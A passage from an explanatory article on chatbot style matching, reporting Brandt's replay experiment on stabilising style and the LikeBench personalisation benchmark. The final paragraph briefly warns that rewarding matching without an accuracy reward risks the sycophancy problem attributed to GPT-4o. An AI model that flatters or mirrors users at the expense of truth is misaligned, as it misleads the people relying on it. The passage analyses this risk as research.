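In Brandt's main test, which replayed conversations between 162 people and a companion chatbot, the compromise reduced matching even less. Combining averaging with a limit on each change lowered matching by 17% and raised stability from 0.542 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 means that consecutive replies have an identical style. Sudden switches between formal and casual wording fell from 0.254 to 0.092. The same pattern appeared in three public collections of dialogue, although matching fell more there.

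Some trade-off between matching the user and staying stable was inevitable, because a perfect copy of a changeable user is just as changeable. But a moderate limit on matching can remove most of the instability while keeping the chatbot's style fairly close to the user's. The experiment doesn't show which policy people would like best, because users in replayed conversations can't react to the new replies. The chatbot also had explicit instructions to adapt. Ordinary chat models match users much less strongly, and in the WildChat logs their default style already kept them fairly stable.

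Some researchers see that stability as a weakness. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models learn what a user likes. Language models played 50 users with detailed personalities, each in ten sessions of five exchanges, and scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. These included matching the user's formality, adapting to the user's emotions and keeping to a comfortable length. Most models improved little or not at all over the sessions, and even GPT-5 adapted less well in longer, noisier conversations than in short ones.

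LikeBench's scores would be easy to use as a reward, and according to the RLHF formula, training on them would increase matching. For anger, the outcome would depend on the graders, because under the instructions a reply should match the user's emotion "with appropriate tone and intensity". One grader might prefer a calm answer to a furious message, while another might prefer one that sounds outraged on the user's behalf. None of the seven scores measures whether the reply is true, so a developer who trained on them without a strong separate reward for accuracy would risk repeating what OpenAI thinks went wrong with GPT-4o.
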